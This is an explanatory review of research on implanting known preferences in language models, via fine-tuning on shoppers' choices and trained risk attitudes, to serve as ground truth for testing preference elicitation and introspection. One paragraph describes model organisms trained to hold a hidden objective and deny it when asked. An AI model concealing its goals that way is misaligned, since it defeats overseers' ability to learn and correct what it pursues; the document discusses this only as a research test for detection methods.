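# Implanting known preferences in language models as ground truth for preference elicitation

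## Why a preference test needs a model whose preferences are known

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what someone or something prefers. With a language model (a neural network that produces text, like those behind chatbots), researchers can ask the model, observe its choices or read its internal activity. AI safety researchers do this to look for goals that nobody meant to train into a model. AI welfare researchers do it because, if a model can fare well or badly at all, getting what it prefers is plausibly part of faring well. Neither group can easily check its results. One way to test an elicitation method is to implant a preference in a model, by training or by instruction, and see whether the method finds it. The implanted preference serves as ground truth, an answer researchers know independently of the method they are testing.

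Checking the methods matters more because they disagree with each other. The most familiar method is forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world to a model, asked which it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. From many such answers they estimated a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred options. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x). This consistency is only weak evidence that the method measures what a model prefers, because a model that always picked the option with the longer description would never give circular answers either.

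Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put the same 15 outcomes, among them shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models through five prompt formats. Forced choice and a format in which the model predicts its own forced choice ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). In two other formats, the model collects points until a rising cost makes it stop. Forced choice correlated with these at 0.01 when the prompt gave the cost in numbers and at -0.29 when it gave the cost in words. The negative figure may come from a sign error, since Hung had to write part of the wording for that format, but the 0.01 does not depend on that wording. In a separate analysis of the five models that gave enough usable answers, 87.6% of what distinguished one model's preferences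 from another's changed with the format. Simulated data with no format effect rarely gave more than 36.5%. The study has a single author and came from a short research sprint.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people express when asked, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, comparing the principles a model endorses in general terms with its decisions in concrete scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the two match in 24 models and found that the result depended on which answers were allowed. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could reply "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. When those replies were also allowed in the concrete dilemmas, the correlation for many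 models fell to zero or below.

Reading a model's internal activity does not settle such disputes if the method is fitted to the model's own choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict how much the model favours a given task. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 on tasks outside the fitting set. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction could also flip the model's choice nearly every time, so that direction matters for choosing. But the utilities used to fit the probe came from the model's pairwise choices, so if those choices misrepresent the model's preferences, the probe's predictions will reproduce the error.

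Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, argue for cross-checking instead, because if several independent measures agree across many conditions, they most likely measure the same thing. They let Claude models move freely among four virtual rooms of letters (favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks, criticism) and compared where the models went with the preferences they had stated earlier. The agreement was notable but uneven. As they point out, disagreement weakens the case for every measure involved and doesn't show which one, if any, is right. Agreement can also mislead, since two formats may agree because they are nearly the same question, as Hung's 0.99 illustrates.

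### Paying people, and why that fails for models

Experimental economists faced this difficulty with human subjects decades ago, and they responded by setting the subjects' preferences instead of guessing them. Vernon Smith set out this method, called induced value theory, in *Experimental economics* (1976). The experimenter invents a worthless good and promises to pay each buyer R(q) for acquiring q units. If a buyer receives £5 for one unit and £8 for two, the second unit is worth exactly £3 to that buyer, who gains by buying it for anything less. The experimenter sets these payments and therefore knows each buyer's demand curve.

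For this to work, the subject has to prefer more money to less, and the amount has to depend on what the subject chooses. Smith also insisted that the subject have a real right to claim the money. Without that right, a subject has no more reason to buy than an investor in Chrysler with no claim on the company's earnings. Finally, the reward should be, as Dixit, Ortmann and colleagues (2017) put it, the dominant source of motivation, so that even a subject who is bored or likes red things still chooses according to the money.

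Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Choice under Oaths*, used induced values to test the choice experiment, a survey format in which people pick between goods that differ in several features. The goods were tokens, each worth the sum of the values of its size, shape and colour, less its cost. Size added £4.00 for a large token and £0.50 for a small one, shape added £6.00 for a square and £1.50 for a circle, and colour added between £1.00 and £2.00. Students at the University of Aberdeen made nine choices, each time buying one of two tokens or neither. When the choices were hypothetical, 56.3% of them were the most profitable ones. Someone tossing a coin between the two tokens would have got half right. Real payment raised the figure only to 59.9%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both results come from an earlier experiment by Luchini and Watson (2014), in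 *Are choice experiments reliable?*. Asking subjects to sign an oath to tell the truth raised the share of correct hypothetical choices to 78.3%.

The oath result complicates the method. The experimenters knew exactly how much each token was worth, but they could not tell from the low score alone whether the survey format was hiding people's preferences or people were not choosing by the money. An experimenter can know what a subject is supposed to prefer without knowing whether the subject actually prefers it, and this is also true when the subject is a model.

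Experimenters cannot pay a language model as they would pay a human subject. It has no bank account, no enforceable claim on anyone and nothing to spend a reward on, so an offer of money in a prompt is just more text. Experimenters also cannot assume that the model wants more of the reward, because that is a claim about its preferences and would itself need an elicitation method to support it. Outcomes that the model picks in forced choice are not a safe substitute for money, since Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that offering them as prizes did not improve models' work. However, researchers can modify the model itself, which they cannot do with a human subject.

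### Three ways to put a preference in

A model's output depends on the text it is given and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), researchers supply prompts with example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they supply a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a copy of the original model as the baseline. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. It does not change the weights, so removing it restores the model's original behavior.

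The first way to implant known preferences is to train a model on choices. Researchers write down a utility function, work out which option it favours in many pairs, and fine-tune the model on those answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this for choices between flats, loans, holidays and so on. Their utility functions were lists of attribute weights, which set how much each feature of an option, such as the size of a flat, counts in the choice. They drew the weights at random and trained the model only on the choices, so a model that later states the weights correctly cannot be repeating them from its training data. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes the same approach with a preset tolerance for risk. Because the target is a number or a short list of numbers, researchers can measure the error of an elicitation method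 precisely. But the implanted preferences are narrow, since a taste in flats need not connect with anything else the model does.

Instructing a persona takes much less work. A persona is a character, with stated traits or goals, that a model is told or trained to play. In this case, the researcher writes the goals into the system prompt. Such instructions can change a model's choices considerably. Gilg and colleagues put theirs at the start of the user's message and found that a line such as "you adore cheese" shifted a model's choices on tasks about cheese. Under an "evil" persona, the model's overall ranking of tasks correlated slightly negatively with its usual one (r = -0.15). But when Mahajan and colleagues gave models a ranked list of 16 values in the system prompt, taken from each model's own earlier answers, the models' choices in dilemmas often matched the list less well than before.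 Even when the instruction works, the right answer is in the text the model has just read, so a questionnaire may recover it by getting the model to copy it out, which is a poor test of the questionnaire.

The third construction is a hidden objective, a goal that the model does not disclose when asked. Researchers first train the model to have the goal. They may use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains on generated articles and reports that describe the wanted fact or behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Then they train the model to deny having the goal. The result is a model organism, a term from biology for a model trained to have a specified property so that researchers can study the property or the methods for detecting it. Since the model is trained to deny the goal when asked directly, the construction tests whether a method can find a preference despite what the model says.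 However, the ground truth is usually a sentence describing the goal, so someone has to judge whether an investigator's guess is close enough.

### Target, native, learned and reported preferences

Suppose researchers want a model to like large flats and dislike high ceilings, with an attribute weight of 2 on floor area and -1 on ceiling height. This specification is the target preference. Before training, the model probably liked high ceilings, as most people do, which is its native preference. After training, the researchers show it new pairs of flats and find the weights that best describe its choices. These weights are the learned preference. The reported preference is the model's answer when asked what it prefers.

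Plunkett and colleagues scored reports against the learned weights, as estimated from the model's choices, rather than against the target. The target is the one thing the researchers know for certain, but if training only half worked, scoring against it would penalize a model that accurately described its half-changed preferences. Using the learned weights is sensible for a method based on asking. It is much less sensible for a method that observes choices, because the standard and the method then draw on the same kind of evidence, and most of the independence that made ground truth useful is lost.

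Estimating a learned preference requires some rule linking utilities to choices, because real choices are noisy. The usual one is the logit choice rule:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(U_A - U_B)/T))

U_A and U_B are the utilities of the two options, and T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Suppose each flat's floor area and ceiling height are scored from 0 to 1. Flat A scores 0.9 and 0.8, so its utility under the target is 2 × 0.9 - 0.8 = 1.0. Flat B scores 0.5 on both, so its utility is 0.5. The model should pick A about 62% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.25, approaching 100% as T approaches zero. Given a set of recorded choices, logistic regression finds the weights that make them most probable.

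Machine learning papers such as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) call this rule the Bradley-Terry model. DPO uses the same rule but replaces U_A - U_B with the increase in the chosen answer's log-probability over training minus the increase in the rejected answer's. Mazeika and colleagues used the similar Thurstonian model, which assumes Gaussian noise.

Under the formula, doubling the weights and T together leaves every probability unchanged, so choices determine the weights only relative to the noise. Pairs with a large gap in utility provide little information, because the probability of choosing the higher-utility option is close to 1 whatever the exact size of the gap. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a matching pattern in which a model's ordering of options was fairly stable but the strength of its preference was not, and the instability appeared only when the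 model was nearly indifferent.

The flats above have a worse problem, which is that A wins under the old taste as well as the new one. If ceiling height has its native weight of +1, A scores 2.6 and B scores 1.5. Only pairs on which the two tastes disagree, such as flats of equal size with different ceilings, can show that training had any effect. A high test score therefore means little without the untrained model's score on the same questions.

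Four questions apply to any of these constructions:

- Did the preference take hold? This calls for new choices, a comparison of the learned preference with the target, and the untrained model's score beside it.
- How widely does it apply? A preference trained in through A-or-B questions might be absent when the model has to trade points against a cost, or write an essay, or answer under another persona's name. If Hung is even roughly right about how much depends on the format, nobody should assume that it carries over.
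- What happened to the native preferences? Training may overwrite them, or leave them in place wherever the training examples did not reach. In the second case an elicitation method could find the native preference, correctly, and get marked wrong.
- What else changed? Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for everything, so it can shift the model's skills, its refusals or the way it describes itself. A method that succeeds on a model altered in those ways may still fail on an ordinary one.

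## Fine-tuning on choices made with random attribute weights

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether language models can describe how they make decisions. They invented a hundred shoppers with random tastes, fine-tuned two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini) on the shoppers' choices, and then asked the models what those choices depended on.

### How the shoppers choose

Each shopper has a familiar name and buys one kind of thing. Macbeth chooses between flats, Thor between refrigerators and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the list, and the researchers tidied it by hand. Each shopper's two options always differ in the same five measurable attributes, which for the vacuum systems include suction power, noise and hose reach. The researchers drew five target weights for each shopper uniformly at random between -100 and +100.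 A positive weight means that the shopper wants more of the attribute, and a negative one less.

Square metres and decibels cannot be added together, so the researchers first rescale each attribute to run from 0 at the bottom of its range to 1 at the top. An option's utility is then

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where the w's are the shopper's weights and the x's are the rescaled attributes. The shopper takes the option with the larger U. Here is one purchase by Macbeth, with made-up weights and made-up flats:

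| Attribute and range | Weight | Flat A (rescaled) | Flat B (rescaled) | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, 40–140 m² | -60 | 120 m² (0.8) | 60 m² (0.2) | -48 | -12 |
| Ceiling height, 2.2–4.2 m | +35 | 3.2 m (0.5) | 2.6 m (0.2) | +17.5 | +7 |
| Natural light, 0–10 | -90 | 9 (0.9) | 3 (0.3) | -81 | -27 |
| Walkability, 0–100 | +70 | 40 (0.4) | 60 (0.6) | +28 | +42 |
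| Age of building, 0–100 years | +15 | 10 years (0.1) | 70 years (0.7) | +1.5 | +10.5 |
| Total | | | | -82 | +20.5 |

This Macbeth buys the small, dark, old flat. The training example made from his purchase contains the two descriptions in ordinary units and the answer "B", but no weights, totals or explanation. The prompt describes the model's job as making hypothetical decisions on behalf of different people, and instructs it to imagine that it is Macbeth and reply with only "A" or "B".

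One purchase reveals very little about a buyer's preferences. A buyer who cared only about walkability would also have chosen Flat B, and so would one who just wanted low ceilings. Fifty purchases rule out most of these alternatives, and the researchers supplied fifty for each shopper, or 5,000 in all. They trained the model on the full set for three epochs.

The shoppers always choose the option with the highest utility (T = 0 in the logit choice rule), so the model can learn only the sign of each weight and its size relative to the other four.

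### What the random weights rule out

With random weights, Macbeth is as likely to dislike light as to like it, and knowing about people, or about Macbeth, doesn't help a model guess which. If the researchers had instead made him want a large, bright flat near the shops, a model trained on his purchases might later report those tastes correctly, but it could have done so without that training, because most people want the same things.

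Guessing would be a problem without this precaution. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on the Qwen3 family of open models. Before any training, all but the smallest model described their own choices better than chance, probably because common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions.

A model could also infer the weights from its recent choices if they were still in its context. To prevent this, Plunkett and colleagues collected choices and reports in separate conversations.

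Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are sceptical of most claims that models can report on their internal states, but they call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature. They note that a single prompt doesn't reveal the model's attribute weights, but anyone who can put many choices to the model can estimate them from its answers, as Plunkett and colleagues did. This weakens the study as evidence of special self-knowledge but is an advantage for testing elicitation methods, since a preference that didn't affect choices would be impossible to check.

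### Checking that the weights took hold

After training, the researchers gave each model 50 new pairs per shopper, one pair per conversation. They estimated each shopper's learned weights by logistic regression on the 50 answers. Across the 500 attributes (five for each of 100 shoppers), the learned weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

These figures are high, but two sets of weights that correlate at 0.85 still disagree on roughly one random pair of options in six. An untrained model should disagree with random targets about half the time, because its preferences are unrelated to them. Training therefore removed most of this disagreement, but a noticeable amount remained.

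Part of the remainder is probably measurement error. Fifty yes-or-no answers do not determine five weights exactly, so the weights estimated from them would miss the target slightly even if the model followed it perfectly. Training has the same limitation, since it also uses only fifty of Macbeth's purchases.

Noise of this kind probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. By a rough calculation, fifty random pairs should give a correlation above 0.9 for a model that follows its target weights without error. In the replication, one 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 0.92, although Atkinson and colleagues estimated each character's weights from only 16 test choices. Sixteen were enough because they recorded the probability the model gave to "A" as well as the letter it favoured, which let them distinguish a choice made with 98% probability from one made with 52%. They also trained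 on many more purchases per character, so the comparison with GPT-4o is not exact.

The other candidate is native preference. If training only partly displaced the model's ordinary liking for bright flats, Macbeth's learned weight on light would end up above its target of -90. Plunkett and colleagues consider this plausible, but their evidence is thin and indirect. They asked the untrained models for weights and compared the answers with the trained models' learned weights. The correlation was 0.10 for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19) and -0.01 for GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o result may reflect some remaining native preference, or it may be chance, since 500 random weights will sometimes match common preferences slightly.

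The correlation of 0.10 could also understate how much of the model's original preferences remain, because a model's reports track those preferences only loosely. On products that the training had not touched, GPT-4o's reports correlated with its choices at only 0.46. If the untrained model's reports are about as accurate, a correlation of 0.10 would be consistent with a correlation of about 0.2 between its original preferences and the new weights. A direct check would be to estimate the untrained model's weights from its choices on the same 100 products, and test how much they help to predict the learned weights beyond what the target weights already predict.

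### Scoring the reports

To get reports, the researchers showed the model two options as before but told it to state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from -100 to 100, not its choice. They did this ten times per shopper and averaged the valid answers. The reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Using GPT-4o's reported weights to choose for Macbeth would match the model's own choice about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

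The researchers compare the model's reported weights with its learned weights, so if training moved Macbeth's weight on light only to -50 when the target was -90, a report of -55 counts as accurate. They compare the learned weights with the targets separately, which lets them tell a failure of training (learned weights far from the target) from a failure of reporting (reports far from the learned weights).

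But the learned weights are a less secure answer key than the target weights. The target weights are random, so a model cannot guess them from common sense. The learned weights may retain some native preference, which a model can guess, so it might get some of its score by describing an ordinary buyer. The untrained models' low scores matter mainly because they show that an ordinary buyer's weights barely match this answer key. Those models score at most 0.10, while the trained models score 0.50 or more. The learned weights are also estimates, and their error lowers the correlation, so the reports are probably a little more accurate than 0.54 suggests.

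In a second round of training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models examples of accurate reports for 50 of the shoppers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers knew of for people reporting their own attribute weights was about 0.80.

Here the study used the target weights as the correct answers, even though the learned weights would have described the model more accurately. This was meant to avoid rewarding a shortcut. If the learned weights are the targets shifted slightly toward common sense, a model trained to report the learned weights could raise its score by shifting every answer the same way, without getting any better at introspection. Training on the targets doesn't reward that shift, but it does teach the model to give slightly wrong answers.

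The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had implanted. The researchers took 100 new characters with new products, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, estimated the models' native weights from 100 choices each, and asked the models to report those weights. The correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

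This result would matter most for studying ordinary models, but random weights do not rule out guessing here. Common sense can predict native tastes in cereal, so a model that became better at describing a typical buyer would show the same improvement. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found something similar in another setting. After fine-tuning, a model's reports matched its behaviour better on a set of decisions called DiscrimEval, but the average behaviour of other models also became a better match, because fine-tuning had made the model's behaviour more typical. Only the gain that remains after subtracting the improvement in the other models' match can count as self-knowledge.

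Training might also improve the model's reports only by teaching it how to use the scale. The prompt asks how "heavily" the model weighted each attribute, on a scale that includes negative numbers. A model might reasonably write 80 for price to indicate that price mattered a lot, when the expected answer is -80 because the buyer wants to pay less. A hundred worked examples, with about half the numbers negative, would correct this misunderstanding. The model's reports would then be more accurate for every product, though its access to its own preferences would not have improved.

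### Macbeth's taste or the model's

All the implanted preferences are those of characters such as Macbeth. The model is prompted to decide on a character's behalf and trained on what that character buys. A shop assistant can pick out a coat for a regular customer and describe what he looks for in one without sharing his taste. The model may have learned Macbeth's preferences in the same way, without adopting them, and its choices and reports would look the same as if it had.

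Together, the tastes also make an odd utility function for a single agent. One shopper may pay extra for quiet and another for noise, and the same model has to act on both preferences. At best, it has learned a hundred separate rules and how to select one from the shopper's name and the product.

Whether this matters depends on what an elicitation method is meant to measure. The learned weights are a suitable ground truth for what guides the model's choices when it acts as Macbeth, but not for what it prefers when nobody has mentioned Macbeth. A method that looked for a dislike of natural light in the plain assistant and found none might be correct.

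The experiment did not need the characters. The researchers included them partly to keep the hundred kinds of choice distinct, and partly because OpenAI trains its models to deny having preferences, which might have interfered. They have since run similar experiments in which the model makes its own choices, and report similar results. This rules out the most obvious reading, that the model is only tracking what fictional shoppers prefer. It does not show that the model cares which flat it gets. That question also arises for characters in general, and a later section discusses it.

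The main experiment also did not test whether a preference carries over to other kinds of product. Each shopper buys only one kind, so we don't know whether Macbeth would also choose a dark hotel room. The prompt for a report has the same system prompt and two-option layout as the prompt for a choice, and only the instruction differs. The correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 therefore come from reports made under conditions very close to those in which the model learned to choose.

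### Where an accurate report comes from

Plunkett and colleagues say the models may have examined their own decision-making, but they caution that the fine-tuning may instead have taught the models both to choose by certain weights and to state those weights. Earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to seek risk and then asked them about it, left the same possibility open.

Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It occurs when an intervention changes an internal state and also makes the model report the change, but the report does not depend on the state. For Macbeth, training might build a mechanism that rejects bright flats and separately store something like the sentence "Macbeth dislikes light". The model would then keep repeating the sentence even if someone removed the mechanism.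 Morris (also an author of the original study) and Plunkett expect such stored descriptions to fail in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot supply one for every situation in advance.

A small experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how easily training a behaviour can also teach a model to report it. The paper fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its answer would be one of 50 random labels. The model was never trained to predict itself, yet when asked what its first word was likely to be, it gave the trained labels more accurately than before fine-tuning. Limiting its vocabulary to the 50 labels did make this task easier. The paper suggests that the model had come to treat the answer to a question as the answer to questions about that answer, which would not require it to look inward.

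Singh and colleagues think stored self-description could explain the attribute-weight results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to introspection. It cites an experiment in which adding a single trained vector to a model's activations made it seek risk. That model also showed awareness of its new tendency, which the paper takes as a sign that some of this awareness comes from introspection. A single vector is a much smaller change than full fine-tuning, but it could still shift the model's choices and its self-description in the same direction through separate mechanisms.

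A more direct remedy is to change the internal state at random while training the model to report it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) replaced an internal signal with a random value while the model ran, and rewarded the model for reporting the replacement. The model could not rely on a stored description of the usual value, because the right answer changed every time. The paper found that reports trained this way also generalized better to unfamiliar inputs. The signals in that work were not attribute weights, so applying the idea to Macbeth would first require finding where the network stores his dislike of light.

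### What open models add

OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-4o, so Plunkett and colleagues could study only its answers. Atkinson and colleagues could also examine their model's internals. Plunkett co-wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent replication. Atkinson and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, on the purchases of 100 characters. They also rescaled each character's target attribute weights so that the largest in absolute value was always 100 or -100.

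Models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, and their learned weights correlated with the target weights at about 0.9. Accurate reports were much rarer. In the first round of training, only the 32-billion-parameter model's reports began to improve again after an initial drop. The 4-billion and 8-billion models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has confirmed why.

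The researchers then tried 15 training set-ups for the 32-billion-parameter model and kept the best. After 1,000 steps, the model's learned weights correlated with the target at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.25. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83. If each step used 32 examples, as the paper's batch size implies, the model had seen about 320 purchases per character by step 1,000 and 960 by step 3,000. These results warrant some caution because the researchers chose this set-up partly for the accuracy of its reports. The gap between choices and reports was also much smaller when the model could reason before answering.

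The delay is evidence against the simplest version of bypassing. If learning to choose like Macbeth automatically produced a statement of his weights, that statement should have appeared by step 1,000, when the choices were already good. Atkinson and colleagues think the preference first has to reach a layer early enough for the model's existing machinery to put it into words. When they removed the adapters layer by layer, the later version of the model lost its trained behaviour five or six layers earlier than the first version did. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, whose reports had been poor, on only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. It still chose well, and its reports became markedly more accurate. Training only the later layers gave reports with accuracy at or below chance.

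To test whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the model, the researchers trained small additional adapters, each for one new character, on top of the model's early and late versions. They ranked the pieces of each adapter by their importance for one of the two tasks, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Adapters with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer pieces to recover a given share of the effect than those with inaccurate reports. So in the models that report accurately, the same weights contribute much of the effect on both tasks, which we would not expect if the reports came from a completely separate stored description. The shared weights could still store something like a fact about Macbeth that the model uses both when it buys and when it reports. On the researchers' main measure of overlap between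 the tasks, accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08, but the two groups' scores overlap, so we can infer little about a single model from a low score.

These results make it harder to use such a model to grade a questionnaire. By the usual check on its choices, the model had learned the preference at both step 1,000 and step 3,000. Yet the same questionnaire, asking directly for the weights, would have looked nearly worthless at step 1,000 and very good at step 3,000. On Google's Gemma-4 models, the researchers saw no such delay within a run, but runs differed from one another in the same way. Among the runs in which the model learned to choose well, some with the 31-billion-parameter model produced reports that correlated with the choices at 0.8 or more, and all the others stayed at 0.3 or below. A low score on one of these models might mean that the questions are bad,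 or that this round of training left the preference somewhere the model cannot describe it from. To tell which, a researcher would need to try the same questions on several models that make the same choices but were trained for different lengths of time or in different layers.

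## Fine-tuning a model to a chosen attitude to risk

An attitude to risk is convenient to implant because it can be described with one number, rather than the five needed for Macbeth's taste in flats. Researchers choose the number, train the model toward it and measure how far the model's choices depart from it. The economists Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Plunkett and colleagues had shown their models only which option each shopper took, while Buchanan and Foster also specified how strongly the model should favour that option.

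### One number for the dislike of risk

The model chooses between two investment portfolios and replies with "A" or "B". The prompt gives two percentages for each portfolio: the expected return m, and the standard deviation s, which measures how widely actual returns spread around m. Buchanan and Foster assume that a return of x is worth x - bx² to the model. The average of x is m, and the average of x² is s² + m², because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. A portfolio's expected utility is therefore

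V = m - bR, where R = s² + m²

The model is risk-averse if b is positive, risk-neutral (only expected return matters) if b is zero, and risk-seeking if b is negative. Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 6% and its standard deviation rises from 10% to 20%. To make up for the extra risk, the expected return would have to rise by about 1.4 percentage points at b = 0.0045, but only 0.03 points at b = 0.0001.

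Before training, Buchanan and Foster estimated b for twelve models. All twelve were risk averse, with b between about 0.003 and 0.011. The value for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0091. They then trained one copy of Llama toward b = 0.0001, which is nearly indifferent to risk, and another toward b = 0.0045. Both targets are below Llama's original value, so both required making the model less risk averse. They did not try to make it more risk averse or risk seeking.

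The target of 0.0001 is more useful as ground truth than the target of 0.0045. A value of 0.0045 is ordinary for a language model, and Google's Gemma 4 31B has almost exactly that value without any special training. An elicitation method that always returned the answer for a typical model would therefore look accurate on the copy of Llama trained to 0.0045. It would be wrong on the nearly neutral copy, since none of the twelve models came close to 0.0001. Plunkett and colleagues drew their weights at random to avoid this problem.

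### From utilities to logits

When a language model is about to write a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The probability of each token is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. If u_A and u_B are the logits of the two letters, then

P(A)/P(B) = e^(u_A)/e^(u_B) = e^(u_A - u_B)

Taking logarithms, the log-odds of A against B equal the gap between the two logits, g = u_A - u_B. Under the logit choice rule, the log-odds should also equal the difference in utility divided by the temperature T. Buchanan and Foster use a scale, here called k, in place of 1/T. Setting the two expressions equal gives the gap that the model ought to produce:

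g* = k(V_A - V_B) = k[(m_A - m_B) - b(R_A - R_B)]

Training adjusts the weights to bring the actual gap close to this target. In its simplest form, the loss is the average squared error over M pairs of portfolios:

L = (1/M) Σ (g - g*)²

If the model favours A too strongly, the error is positive and training lowers the gap, whereas training raises the gap if the model favours A too weakly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answer "A" keeps pushing the gap up, because a larger gap always makes "A" more probable. Target gaps put the strength of each preference into the training data as well as its direction, so two portfolios of nearly equal value should end up with nearly even odds.

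Suppose portfolio A offers 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B offers 12% with a standard deviation of 45%. Then R is 100 + 36 = 136 for A and 2,025 + 144 = 2,169 for B. The table shows the choice for both targets at k = 1 and for the untrained Llama at its own estimated values.

| | Target b = 0.0001 | Target b = 0.0045 | Untrained Llama, b = 0.0091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 5.99 | 5.39 | 4.76 |
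| Utility of B | 11.78 | 2.24 | -7.78 |
| Difference, A minus B | -5.80 | 3.15 | 12.54 |
| Scale k | 1 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Logit gap | -5.80 | 3.15 | 0.48 |
| Probability of A | 0.3% | 96% | 62% |

The targets imply opposite choices on this pair, with the preferred portfolio changing at b = 6/2,033, or about 0.003. The untrained Llama has the largest b of the three but picks the safe portfolio only 62% of the time, because its scale is so small that even a large difference in utility barely affects its choice. Training therefore had to both lower b and make the model choose much more decisively.

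### What went into the training

Buchanan and Foster used a more elaborate loss than the squared error. They replaced the square with a Huber penalty, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, so that a few pairs with enormous gaps do not dominate. They also added three terms to encourage good behaviour in general. The first penalizes any probability that the model gives to answers other than the permitted letters. The second penalizes the model if the gap does not reverse when the two portfolios swap places. The third penalizes any change in the odds between A and B when the menu gains a third portfolio that is worse than both.

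The cautious copy was trained on about 2,000 ordinary pairs, 2,000 pairs in which one portfolio was better on both counts, 2,000 pairs of equal utility and some smaller sets. Training took two passes through the data and less than an hour. The nearly risk-neutral copy needed twice as many equal-utility pairs, more pairs at the edges of the range and five passes.

For the nearly neutral target, Buchanan and Foster trained three versions with k set to 1, 2 and 4. After training, the estimated scales were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991, so this kind of training can set the strength of a preference very precisely. They kept the version with k = 1, partly because it did best of the three on two of their consistency tests, so its scores on those tests are somewhat inflated.

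For the cautious copy, they instead tied the scale to the spread of the untrained model's logit gaps. The copy's estimated scale was 0.72. On the example pair, the fitted formula gives portfolio A a probability of about 91%, compared with 96% at a scale of 1. Anyone using this copy to grade a method that measures strength of preference should use the estimated scale.

### How close the models came to their targets

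After training, Buchanan and Foster showed each model new pairs in both orders and recorded its logit gaps. For each pair, they took half the difference between the two gaps, which cancels any constant bias toward the letter A. They then fitted the resulting values as a weighted sum of the difference in m and the difference in R. The weight on m estimates k and the weight on R estimates -kb, so dividing the second weight by the first and reversing the sign gives b.

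| | Nearly neutral copy | Cautious copy |
|---|---|---|
| Target b | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| Estimated b | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Standard error | 0.000003 | 0.000017 |
| 95% interval | 0.000081 to 0.000093 | 0.004527 to 0.004593 |
| Distance from target, in standard errors | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence interval, but their printed figures put both outside it. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the table shows the intervals calculated from those figures. Rounding cannot explain the discrepancy. Even if the first standard error were 0.0000035, the largest value that rounds to 0.000003, the target would still be more than three standard errors from the estimate.

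The match is nevertheless close. The nearly neutral copy misses its target by about 13% and the cautious copy by 1.3%. On the example pair, these errors change the difference in utility by 0.03 and 0.12 respectively, too little to matter to the choice. The claim of statistical agreement is wrong, but for most purposes the models behave as Buchanan and Foster intended. A researcher comparing two estimators that are each accurate to within a few per cent should score them against the estimated b rather than the target.

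The standard errors are also less informative than usual. A model produces the same logits every time for the same prompt, so there is no sampling noise, and the standard errors instead reflect how far the gaps deviate from the formula. They don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs with the same target, and that variation could easily be larger.

The formula fits the trained models much better than it fits the original Llama. It accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the nearly neutral copy's gaps and 99.4% in the cautious copy's, compared with 89% in the original's. So the learned preference has the target's shape as well as roughly the right value of b. If the models had learned a cruder rule, such as refusing any standard deviation above 30%, the fit should have been much worse.

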